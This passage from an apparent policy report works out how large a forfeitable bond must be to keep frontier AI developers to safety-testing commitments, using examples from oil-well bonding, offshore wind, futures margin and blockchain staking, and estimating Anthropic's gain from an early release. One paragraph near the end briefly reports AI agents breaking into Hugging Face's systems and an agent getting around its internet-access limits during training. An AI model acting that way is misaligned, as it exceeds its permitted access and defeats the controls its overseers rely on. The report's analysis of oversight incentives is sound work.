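| 99% | $20.5 billion | $27.3 billion | $1.37 billion |

Uncertainty about the gain therefore adds far more to the bond than wrongful forfeitures do. Better information would allow a smaller bond. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, a bond of $6.1 billion would cover 95% of cases. Officials could ask for the developer's sales forecasts, but a developer that knew their purpose would have a reason to understate them. Forecasts it had already given to investors would be more trustworthy, because it would have wanted to look successful to them.

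In the running example, the $13.8 billion bond is slightly larger than the penalty from the standard enforcement formula, which divides the expected harm of $10 billion by 0.75 to get $13.3 billion. Sizing the bond to the gain therefore saves no money here. But if the probability of catastrophe after a breach were 10% instead of 1%, the standard penalty would rise to $133 billion, while the bond would stay at $13.8 billion.

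The harm does matter when officials choose how much of the distribution to cover. In the remaining 5% of cases the developer profits from breaching, however great the harm, and the objection from 1993 applies in full. Officials who thought a catastrophe fairly likely might reasonably insist on covering 99%, which would double the bond. They should also be wary of the lognormal assumption, because nobody has enough data on very large gains to know how often they occur.

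### Penalties that start from the gain

Courts and agencies in the United States already base some penalties on the gain. The simplest is *disgorgement*, an order to hand over the profits of wrongdoing. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, report that the decision settled a disagreement among the federal appeals courts. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Pecuniary Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, the Court reasoned that disgorgement is meant to strip wrongdoers of unjust gains, so investors' losses do not determine its size.

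This supports the idea that a penalty can be legitimate without matching any harm, but disgorgement alone would be too small to work as a bond. According to Mondaq, the Court held in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) that disgorgement counts as an equitable remedy only if it benefits the victims and does not exceed the wrongdoer's illicit profits. Such an order includes no safety margin or allowance for wrongdoers who escape, so it would fail to deter the developer for the same reason as the original $2 billion deposit.

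Some criminal fines can go higher. Polinsky and Shavell cite the federal racketeering statute, which allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits of the offence. A bond of twice the gain deters breach only if q − f is at least one half. In the running example, officials who estimated the gain at $2 billion would set the bond at $4 billion, which would deter the developer as long as its true gain was no more than $3 billion. Under the lognormal assumption, the true gain is within that limit about two-thirds of the time.

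The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long estimated what violators gain by breaking the law. It bases its civil penalties on recovering that gain, according to the EPA Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. The agency calculates most of these gains with a computer model called BEN, which covers pollution-control costs that the violator delayed or avoided. For example, a factory that installs a $10 million filter three years late, and earns 8% a year on the money in the meantime, gains about $2.6 million from the delay. It also keeps any money it would have spent running the filter during those three years.

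Penalties usually include more than the gain. *The Role of EPA's BEN Model in Establishing Civil Penalties* explains that several environmental laws authorise penalties that both remove the savings and account for harm to health and the environment. One statute that Polinsky and Shavell cite is especially close to the developer's case because its minimum penalty is the economic value of delayed compliance to the owner.

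The EPA had much more trouble measuring *illegal competitive advantage*, its term for gains beyond delayed or avoided costs. It asked for public comments on how to do so in October 1996, according to EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005). Its enforcement office wrote a paper on the subject in 2003, and EPA's *Notification of an Upcoming Science Advisory Board Meeting* (2005) shows that it was still seeking expert advice two years later. This is a bad sign for AI bonds, because most of the developer's $2 billion comes from reaching customers before its rivals do. BEN would capture the saved testing fees, which are probably the smallest part of the gain.

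The closest precedent for dividing the gain by a probability is a proposal rather than existing law. *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2015) suggested that a careless injurer should pay what he saved by omitting a precaution, divided by the probability that he would be liable. *Torts and Restitution* (Cooter and Porat, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who saves 20 by omitting a test. The omission causes harm of 1,000 in one case in ten. Ordinary damages would be 1,000, but damages slightly above 200 are enough to make the doctor perform the test. The paper also notes that taking the 20 from every doctor who omitted the test, whether or not harm followed, would have the same economic effect. That penalty is process-triggered and sized to the gain, but without a margin, a small underestimate of the test's cost would leave doctors better off omitting it.

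### Who should hold the money and judge the breach?

Both q and f depend on the people who run the scheme. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson compared deposits that support business agreements to the hostages rulers once exchanged to guarantee treaties. He developed the comparison in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), where a supplier must buy specialised equipment before a customer decides whether to take delivery.

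In an invented example of his model, the product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the customer. The equipment costs $10 and has no other use, and making the product costs a further $20. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier breaks even at a price of about $35.50, and the customer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that. If the customer forfeits $10 by cancelling, the supplier breaks even at a price of $30. The customer then takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than the $20 it costs to make, which is exactly when it is worth making.

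Williamson warns that using cash as the hostage gives the holder a reason to provoke a breach. A supplier who wants the deposit can withhold information the customer needs, or do the bare minimum the contract requires, until the customer cancels. In the AI example, a laboratory that received forfeited deposits could drag out its tests past week ten and accuse the developer of releasing too early. If this happened often enough to raise f from 0.05 to 0.25, the minimum bond would rise to $3.6 billion even without a margin, and an innocent developer would expect to lose $900 million.

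Williamson suggests giving a hostage that its holder has little reason to keep, which he calls an ugly princess. A king who loves two daughters equally and must give up one as a hostage should send the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. The equivalent for a bond is a deposit that the developer badly wants back but that does not benefit the trustee, the laboratory or the adjudicator. In Williamson's supply contract, a hostage of no value to the supplier would leave him uncompensated for his equipment, so he would raise his price. A safety bond avoids this drawback because it is meant to deter a breach, not to compensate the holder.

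Paying forfeited deposits into the public treasury, as in the running example, comes fairly close to this, because no individual official gains much from seizing one. But a government short of money or hostile to a particular developer might still press for a forfeiture, so the adjudicator should not depend on ministers for reappointment. Paying the money to rival developers would be worse, since they would gain both the deposit and a weaker competitor.

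Hostages can also fail because the holder is unwilling to act. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman recounts how King Stephen of England took John Marshall's son William to guarantee an agreement. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could father more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it, which had the same effect as waiving the forfeiture of a bond. Friedman explains that Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the hostage, which is the same mistake as setting a bond below the gain.

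Even an honest holder will face situations the contract does not cover. If a fire closed the laboratory in week eight, for example, the parties might disagree about whether the developer could finish the tests elsewhere. Williamson observes that complex contracts always have such gaps and suggests arbitration by knowledgeable third parties as one way to fill them. This suggests that the trustee of an AI bond should only hold the money, and that a separate panel that understands the tests should decide whether a breach occurred. The panel should receive the same fee whatever it decides.

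The scheme's designer also has to choose how much proof the panel should require. Stricter proof would protect innocent developers but let more guilty ones keep their bonds. Suppose it lowered f from 0.05 to 0.01 and q from 0.8 to 0.6. With the 95% margin, the bond would rise from $13.8 billion to $17.6 billion, but the expected loss to a developer that kept its word would fall from $690 million to $176 million. A developer with plenty of spare assets would probably prefer the larger bond, but one that could barely raise $13.8 billion could not post it.

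## What has happened in other industries when bonds were above or below the gain?

Several industries already take deposits against broken promises, and their experience partly tests the condition B ≥ G/q. Oil companies promise to seal old wells, wind developers promise to build, futures traders promise to pay their losses, and the computers that run some blockchains must follow the rules of a shared ledger. The first two cases show what companies did when the deposit was smaller than the gain from breach. The other two are more useful for their methods of calculating the deposit.

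### Oil and gas wells

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it and clean up the site. An unplugged well can pollute groundwater and leak methane, but plugging it earns the operator nothing. A small company with few assets may prefer to walk away, leaving the government with an *orphan well*. Governments therefore ask for a bond and keep it if the operator abandons the well. The gain from breach is roughly the cost of plugging, and an inspector can easily see whether the well is plugged.

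Oil and gas bonds on federal land have been far smaller than the gain from abandoning a well. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2024), a budget watchdog, the Department of the Interior estimates that reclaiming a well costs about $71,000, while the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well. An operator that abandoned a well and lost the whole bond would still save almost $69,000. *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), also from Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports at least 15,913 known orphan wells on federal and tribal land by the end of 2021. This is consistent with the condition that a bond must exceed the gain from breach, but does not prove it, because a bankrupt operator may leave its wells unplugged whatever it stands to lose.

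Texas provides better evidence. In June 2001 its legislature passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond or an equivalent. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the change to measure how bankruptcy protection affects the industry. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so for a year Boomhower could compare firms that had posted bonds with similar firms that had not yet needed to.

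Many small operators left the industry. The share of firms leaving that year rose by about five to seven percentage points, from a base of roughly 10%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left, compared with 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Small firms also transferred many of their leases to other operators.

After the change, departing firms left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Allowing for the number of leases each firm operated, the fall was 65%. Violations of the rules on water protection and well plugging fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the fall in blowouts shrank to 51%, but the result for orphan wells barely changed. The American Economic Association's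 *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully. The judgment-proof theory predicts this, since large drillers already had enough assets to lose.

The Texas bonds were surprisingly small. Operators had to post $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for more than ten but fewer than 100, and $250,000 for 100 or more, according to the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003). Boomhower puts the state's spending per well at $5,600 for plugging alone and about $23,000 for plugging and cleaning up the site. At the lower figure, a $25,000 bond would cover four wells, and an operator who abandoned ten would save $56,000 and lose the $25,000 bond.

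The bond could still work because it was about as large as the gain for operators with only a few wells. It also changed who stayed in business, because operators usually buy such bonds from insurers, who charge more to firms with weak finances or bad records. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Insurers could not screen the few frontier AI developers this way, so the Texas result is weak support for setting an AI bond below the gain.

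The Texas case is stronger support for setting a bond below the harm. Boomhower estimates, with many caveats, that an orphan well does about $119,900 of damage on average. Most of this comes from a roughly 3% chance that the well will contaminate a water source, which would cost about $4.3 million. A bond would have to be $4.3 million per well to cover the contamination. If the state could keep the bond only after contamination, it would need to be about $175,000 to outweigh the $5,600 saved by not plugging the well. If the state could keep the bond whenever a well was left unplugged, slightly more than $5,600 would be enough. Texas used this last rule and required bonds far below the first two amounts, yet abandonment fell by about two-thirds.

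Texas also allowed some operators to pay a yearly fee instead of posting a bond. One version cost 12.5% of the bond, or $3,125 for an operator with ten wells. Opponents of a 2003 bill to make such fees easier to use complained that the fees would not cover the cost of plugging. A more basic problem is that the fees were non-refundable, so they gave operators no reason to plug their wells.

A bond can also become too small over time. The bond for ten or fewer wells was still $25,000 in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 91.1042*. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of plugging a single well between $20,000 and $180,000. GDHM's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* reports that the number of orphan wells in Texas fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, then rose to 9,715 by August 2015. Those totals also depend on how many wells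 the state plugged itself, so the rise can't be blamed on the bonds alone.

Operators can also pass the obligation to plug a well to someone with less to lose. According to the NBER's summary, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that, five years after a sale, idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had not. The gap was larger when the buyer was small. Some of these sales are innocent, since a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well profitable for longer. But a bond sized to the seller's position may be useless against the buyer, so the authorities need to check it again at every sale.

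The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land to drillers, raised its minimum bonds in 2024. The minimum rose from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease, and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in one state (BLM, *Final Onshore Oil and Gas Leasing Rule Bonding Fact sheet*, 2024). Operators with older, smaller bonds have until 22 June 2027 to increase them (BLM, *Oil and Gas Bonding*), so it is too early to know whether the change has reduced abandonment.

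BLM's bond increase may never take full effect. In June 2026 BLM proposed returning to bonds of $10,000 and $25,000, as KUNC's *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (2026) reports. Small operators had complained that they could not afford the new bonds and that the companies selling bonds did not solve the problem, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. Under the proposal, BLM would instead review each bond every five years and raise it where necessary. Comments closed on 24 August 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed.

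New Mexico, by contrast, raised its minimum bond for oil and gas companies on state trust land in September 2026 to $150,000, up from between $10,000 and $25,000, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). The table compares these rules for an operator with ten wells.

| Rule | Minimum bond for ten wells | Cost of plugging ten wells | Bond as a share of the cost |
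|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, from 2002 | $25,000 | $56,000 to $230,000 | 11% to 45% |
| Federal land in one state, before 2024 | $25,000 | $710,000 | 4% |
| Federal land in one state, 2024 rule | $500,000 | $710,000 | 70% |
| New Mexico trust land, from September 2026 | $150,000 | At least $1 million | At most 15% |

The Texas costs are in 2012 dollars, which makes that bond look a little smaller than it was. Officials can ask for more than the minimum, but even the increased minimums are below the gain for an operator with ten wells. A flat sum also doesn't account for large differences in cost. KUNC reports state estimates of about $92,000 per well in Colorado and $5,000 to $7,000 in Wyoming.

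These rules fell short even though the gain, the avoided cost of plugging a well, was easy to measure from contractors' quotes. A four-week head start in AI has no market price. Partial success is also more useful with oil wells than with AI. Cutting well abandonment by two-thirds saves a state a lot of money, but the same reduction in skipped safety tests might still leave a serious chance of catastrophe.

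### Ocean Wind 1

The Danish wind company Ørsted promised New Jersey that it would build a wind farm, Ocean Wind 1, by the end of 2025. It put up a $100 million guarantee and agreed to pay another $200 million towards the state's offshore wind industry, according to Fortune (2024). It would forfeit the full $300 million if it did not build the wind farm. In October 2023 it cancelled Ocean Wind 1 and a second project, saying they no longer made financial sense because of inflation, supply problems and insufficient tax credits.

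Ørsted's gain from breach was the loss it avoided by not building. An outsider cannot calculate that loss as easily as the cost of plugging a well, but the company's decision gives a lower limit. Ørsted must have expected to lose more by building than by paying to leave, whether or not it expected to pay the whole $300 million.

The day after the cancellation, Orsted wrote to the state's Board of Public Utilities to withdraw from the forfeiture agreement, arguing that the board had never given it final approval, according to WHYY's *Orsted wants out of $300M forfeiture for scrapped New Jersey offshore wind*. Governor Phil Murphy vowed to "fight like hell to keep" all of the money, according to Utility Dive. In May 2024 the two sides settled for $125 million and dropped their claims against each other over both projects.

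New Jersey easily detected this breach because Ørsted announced it, but the state received only 42% of what the agreement promised. If a company expected such a settlement from the start, a $300 million bond would deter it only from breaches worth less than $125 million. To offset a gain of $300 million, the bond would have to be $720 million. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by disputing whether an agency had properly approved the contract. The agency should complete every approval before the developer starts the tests, and the trustee should hold the whole sum by then.

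The case also shows how the gain can grow after the parties have fixed the bond. Rising costs made cancellation more valuable to Ørsted, while its obligation stayed at $300 million. That may have been acceptable in New Jersey, because if a wind farm would cost more than it is worth, it may be better for the developer to pay and leave, as the customer does in Williamson's supply contract. A safety test is different because an AI developer's gain from skipping it could double when a rival announces a launch, without the model becoming any safer.

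### Futures margin

Futures exchanges adjust the deposit every day as the gain from breach changes. A futures contract commits one party to buy something, such as wheat, from another at a fixed price on a later date. If the market price falls below the fixed price, the buyer would save money by backing out, and if it rises above, the seller would earn more by doing so. Both sides therefore deposit money, called *margin*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago explains that margin is a performance bond, not a down payment on the goods.

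Suppose a trader agrees to buy $100,000 of wheat and the exchange takes a $5,000 deposit, called margin. The wheat then loses $3,000 in value each day for ten days. If accounts were settled only at the end, the trader could avoid a $30,000 loss by defaulting and forfeit only his $5,000. But the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, deducts each day's loss from his deposit and closes his position if he doesn't replace the money. Defaulting on any one day would therefore let him avoid at most $3,000 in new losses, which is less than the $5,000 the clearing house already holds.

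The trader's margin therefore has to cover only the price change he might face before the exchange can act, not everything he might lose over the life of the contract. In an example from *Funding a Futures Account*, a speculator in butter futures deposits $1,485 per contract and must add money or reduce his position if the balance drops below $1,100. Because the exchange holds the money and can see the market price, q is close to one and the deposit needs little extra to allow for missed breaches.

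*Competition among Exchanges* formalises an argument by Telser (1981) and Miller (1988) that exchanges strike a balance when they set margin deposits, because a larger deposit gives more protection against default but ties up more of the traders' money. Setting deposits too low can also hurt the exchange. According to *Valuing the Futures-Market Performance Guarantee* (2005), an exchange that charges too little for guaranteeing its contracts subsidises its riskiest traders and eventually damages its own credibility. The Chicago Fed points out that margins are only one of many protections, so the fact that futures markets usually function does not by itself show that the deposits are the right size.

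A trustee could copy part of this method by requiring an AI developer to add to its bond when the gain from breach rises. In the running example, the $2.67 billion bond is just enough for a gain of $2 billion. If a rival's announcement doubled the gain in week five, the trustee would have to ask for another $2.67 billion. But the developer could refuse and release its model at once, which would gain it $4 billion and increase its expected forfeiture by only $2 billion.

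An exchange has the same problem when a price moves by more than the margin covers before the next settlement. But the exchange can still close the trader's position, whereas a trustee cannot undo the release of a model. The exchange can also calculate the trader's gain from a public price, while being first with a new model has no daily market price. Top-ups might help with slow changes in the gain, but the original bond would still need a large buffer for sudden ones.

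### Deposits in proof-of-stake blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central authority. In a *proof-of-stake* system, the operators of these computers, called validators, deposit cryptocurrency as a *stake*. If a validator provably breaks the rules, for example by approving two conflicting versions of the record, the software can destroy some or all of its stake. The gain from breach is the profit from breaking the rules, such as money that validators could steal by rewriting the record.

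In *restaking*, validators pledge the same stake to several services at once. This earns them more from each dollar they deposit, but also lets them attack several services while losing the deposit only once. According to *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025), the restaking system EigenLayer introduced the first formal model of this problem. Durvasula and Roughgarden extended the model in *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024).

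The safety condition compares the cost of every possible attack with its profit. Take any group of validators that together control enough stake to corrupt some set of services. The network is secure if, for every such group,

total stake of the group ≥ total profit from corrupting those services.

Suppose three validators have each staked $10 million, and any two of them can corrupt a service and steal $12 million. Two attackers would lose $20 million, so the service is safe. If the validators also secure a second service worth $12 million to an attacker, two of them could corrupt both, gaining $24 million and losing the same $20 million. The network is no longer safe, although each service looks safe on its own. Each validator would need a stake of at least $12 million.

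The same problem would arise if one safety bond covered several commitments. If the $2.67 billion bond also backed a second commitment worth $2 billion to break, the developer could break both, gain $4 billion and increase its expected loss by only $2 billion. The bond would have to be $5.33 billion to deter this.

Durvasula and Roughgarden also worked out how much damage an accident could do. A software error might destroy part of the stake even though no validator had misbehaved, just as a bond might be wrongly forfeited. The remaining stake might then be too small to prevent an attack, which would destroy more stake and make another attack possible. They found that if the cost of every attack exceeds its profit by 10%, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stake cannot lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%.

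To see where this limit comes from, suppose the network holds $1 billion in stake and loses $1 million through an error. Suppose also that validators with x million dollars of stake can now attack profitably, so the profit is more than x million. Before the error, these validators and the owners of the lost $1 million could have carried out the same attack together, at a cost of x + 1 million. The 10% buffer means that x + 1 was at least 1.1 times the profit in millions, and therefore more than 1.1x. So x is less than 10, and the attack and the error together destroy less than $11 million. Durvasula and Roughgarden showed that a chain of attacks is equivalent to a single one, so the limit covers the whole chain.

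By the same reasoning, the total loss could be up to 101 times the original error with a buffer of 1%, and up to three times the error with a buffer of 50%. Without enough of a buffer, an accident can set off a chain of attacks that consumes all of the stake. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) notes that Durvasula and Roughgarden constructed an infinite family of networks in which this happens.

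A developer that wrongly forfeited its bond would be in a similar position to a validator after a software error. Until it posted a new bond, it would have no deposit to lose by breaking its other commitments. The trustee should therefore require a new bond before the developer's next release, or hold a separate bond for each commitment.

Separate bonds would also be simpler to check. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* argues that the buffer a service needs can depend on any number of other services that share its validators. Durvasula and Roughgarden partly answer this with local conditions that guarantee the security of a particular service or group of services. EigenLayer's original model made validators commit their whole stake to every service they joined. In 2025, *Elastic Restaking Networks* compared different ways of sharing stake to find which were more robust.

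These results all assume that validators attack whenever it is profitable, so they show how to calculate a deposit, not how people behave after posting one. They also apply to a kind of breach that is unusually well suited to deposits. A validator that approves two conflicting records leaves proof that software can check, and the software can take the deposit without a court. Designers can also roughly estimate what an attacker could steal from a service by looking at how much money it holds.

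## How much does a frontier developer gain by breaking a safety process?

The running example assumes that a four-week head start is worth $2 billion. Developers do not publish such a figure, but Anthropic disclosed much of the information needed to estimate it on 26 October 2026, when it filed a share prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic is easier to study than Google or Meta because almost all its revenue comes from AI, whereas their advertising revenue would make the effect of a late model hard to see.

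In the prospectus, Anthropic listed its safety measures among the risks to its business, warning that they "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not adopt them, TechCentral.ie reports. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect the model against theft. Such pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. To size a bond, officials would have to turn those warnings into a sum of money.

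### What makes up the gain

A developer that releases a model early starts selling it sooner. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, but a company without a new model would not lose 80% of its sales. Suppose customers spend $100 million a month on an old model. When a better one arrives, they spend $90 million on the new model and $20 million on the old. The new model brings in 82% of revenue but has raised total revenue by only 10%, and the gain from releasing early depends on that increase.

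An early release can also win customers who would otherwise have signed with a rival. These customers may be worth more than the early sales, because they keep buying and tend to buy more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers who spent $100 on Anthropic's models a year earlier would now be spending about $900. But customers can also leave quickly. Many have no long-term contract, and five provided roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

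Delaying a launch also costs money. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including which computing bills would continue and what the company would still owe its customers. *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about $10 billion in the third quarter, which is about $3.3 billion a month. If Anthropic had reserved 3% of that capacity for a model it could not yet sell, and could not use the capacity for anything else, each month of delay would waste about $100 million.

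A better model makes it easier to raise money, but this matters mainly to a developer that is about to do so. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion. If a delay had lowered the price by 1%, the sellers would have received $810 million less. At other times, a higher share price shouldn't be added to the gain, because it reflects future revenue that the gain already includes. Managers who own shares may still care about the price, which can change a lot. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances.

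Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November it would try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model this way, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a general waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had recently examined Anthropic's research from the inside. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

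Those figures give a rough upper limit on how much research progress a developer would lose during a waiting period. If the wait undid all of AI's contribution to the speed-up, research would fall from twice its former speed to 1.2 times, and a 90-day wait would set the developer back 36 days. In practice researchers would still have the previous model. If working without the newest one slowed them by 10%, the same wait would set the developer back nine days. A promise to delay only the public release would not slow research in this way, since the developer can use the model internally while an outside laboratory tests it.

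### A formula for an early release

Suppose a developer brings a release forward by d months. Its gain is roughly

G = d × [m × R × (u + k × T) + c] + F + h × v

R is the developer's monthly revenue, and u is the proportion by which selling the new model raises it. For each month of delay, the developer would lose a fraction k of its monthly revenue to rivals, and those customers would stay away for T months. The margin m is what remains of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer. Waiting costs c a month, and F is the extra money from any share sale. A head start of h months on the next model, with each month worth v, is worth h × v.

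Only R is well known. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the three months to 30 September, or about $5.65 billion a month.

The filing also helps with the margin. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was about 15% in the third quarter, but that figure charges sales with research and other costs that the company would pay whenever it released the model. Computing and infrastructure took about 59% of revenue. Since this includes the cost of training, serving an extra dollar of sales probably cost less than 59 cents, and 40% is a cautious estimate of m. (It could be lower if the company had to rent expensive short-term capacity to serve those sales.)

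Revenue growth puts a rough ceiling on u. Anthropic's revenue rose 145% in the second quarter, or about 35% a month, and 47% in the third on the revised figures, or about 14% a month. If all the growth depended on new models, releasing one a month late would leave revenue about a month behind where it would have been. Some growth comes from customers finding more uses for existing models, so the true effect should be smaller.

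The values of k and T are guesses. For scale, Anthropic's five largest customers bring in an average of about 5% of Anthropic's revenue each. The table applies the formula to a release brought forward by one month, slightly longer than the head start in the running example. The results are this report's own rough calculations, not Anthropic's figures.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
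| Monthly revenue (R) | $5.65 billion | $5.65 billion | $5.65 billion |
| Extra sales from having the new model (u) | 5% | 14% | 35% |
| Revenue lost to rivals per month of delay (k) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Months those customers stay away (T) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Margin on extra sales (m) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Monthly cost of waiting (c) | $0 | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Extra money from a share sale (F) | $0 | $0 | $0.8 billion |
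| Head start on the next model (h × v) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Gain from one month (G) | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $8.3 billion |

The assumed $2 billion was a reasonable guess, since it falls between the middle and high estimates. Most of the spread comes from the customers a delay would lose, who account for $0.6 billion of the middle estimate and $5.4 billion of the high one. The filing gives less information about k and T than about the other inputs.

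The inputs are unlikely to all be at their high values at once. But R is an average for a quarter that has already ended. If revenue kept growing at 14% a month, it would double in less than six months, and most of the gain would double with it. A bond set in spring and not revised could be badly out of date by autumn.

### Cheap, middling and dear commitments

Some process commitments cost a developer very little, such as a promise to publish a report on each model's risks or to give outside evaluators access to its staff and records. The direct gain from breaking such a promise is mostly saved staff time. Anthropic's revenue per employee was a little over $6.6 million in the year to September, according to Financial Express. At that rate, five people's work for a month is worth about $3 million, ten people's work for three months $17 million, and 50 people's work for three months $83 million.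 These figures overstate the gain, because the company would not lose $6.6 million of sales for each person it reassigned.

The larger loss from openness comes from what outsiders might find. If a report would reveal a fault serious enough to stop a release, the developer gains roughly as much by suppressing it as by breaking a promise to delay. A $100 million bond might be enough to make the developer publish its routine reports but too small to make it publish that one. Access for evaluators raises the same problem. Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks, but Tech Trenches notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

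The formula was designed for a promise to hold a release until tests are complete, which is a middling commitment. If the most profitable breach is to skip the whole ten-week testing programme (about 2.3 months), the middle estimate becomes $2.7 billion and the high estimate $18 billion.

The expensive commitments are promises to stop training more capable models. Suppose a developer promises to stop for six months if certain dangers appear. The one-month formula is a poor guide because a developer that stopped for that long might fall a generation behind. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue is $68 billion. If stopping reduced a year's revenue by 10%, at a 40% margin, Anthropic would lose $2.7 billion. A 30% reduction for a year at a 60% margin would cost it $12 billion, and an 80% reduction for two years at an 80% margin would cost it $87 billion.

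| Commitment | Low gain | Middle gain | High gain | Minimum bond for the middle and high gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report or admit evaluators | $3 million | $17 million | $83 million | $22 million to $110 million |
| Hold a release for one month | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $8.3 billion | $1.6 billion to $11 billion |
| Hold a release for ten weeks | $0.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $18 billion | $3.6 billion to $24 billion |
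| Stop training more capable models for six months | $2.7 billion | $12 billion | $87 billion | $16 billion to $116 billion |

The last column divides the gain by 0.75, as before, to allow for missed breaches and wrongful forfeitures. That divisor is probably too optimistic for a promise to stop training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run the company delayed, or will see when the run begins. If the detection probability were 0.4, the bond for the middle gain would rise from $16 billion to $35 billion.

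A developer that stopped training would also save money on computing. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its longer contracts. If it could serve customers with the chips it normally uses for training, it might avoid up to $10 billion of this spending in six months. That saving would offset most of the middle estimate and exceed the low one. Since developers don't stop training to save this money, they presumably expect to lose much more than the low estimate by stopping.

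The high estimate may also be too low, because it assumes no growth. A 10% fall in a $1.5 trillion valuation would already be $150 billion. Anthropic's plans depend on continued training. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

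### The delays that developers accepted in 2026

Developers nevertheless accepted several delays in 2026, even though no bond required them to. Anthropic had a new class of model, Mythos, ready by February but did not release it to the public until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company held it back for safety. He wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches).

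At second-quarter revenue of about $3.9 billion a month, the formula's middle inputs give a cost of about $3 billion for those four months, excluding idle computing. The accounts don't show any such loss. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while it was still withholding Mythos from the public. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, but a company can withhold its best model for several months and still prosper.

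OpenAI's delays followed accidents or safety concerns. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run, so OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

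Anthropic's latest delay was a policy choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development and announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. This is probably the delay that the prospectus had already mentioned. If it makes the next model reach customers six weeks later, the cost is about $1.6 billion on the middle inputs and $10 billion on the high ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. At the company's average revenue per employee, their time is worth at least $660 million a year.

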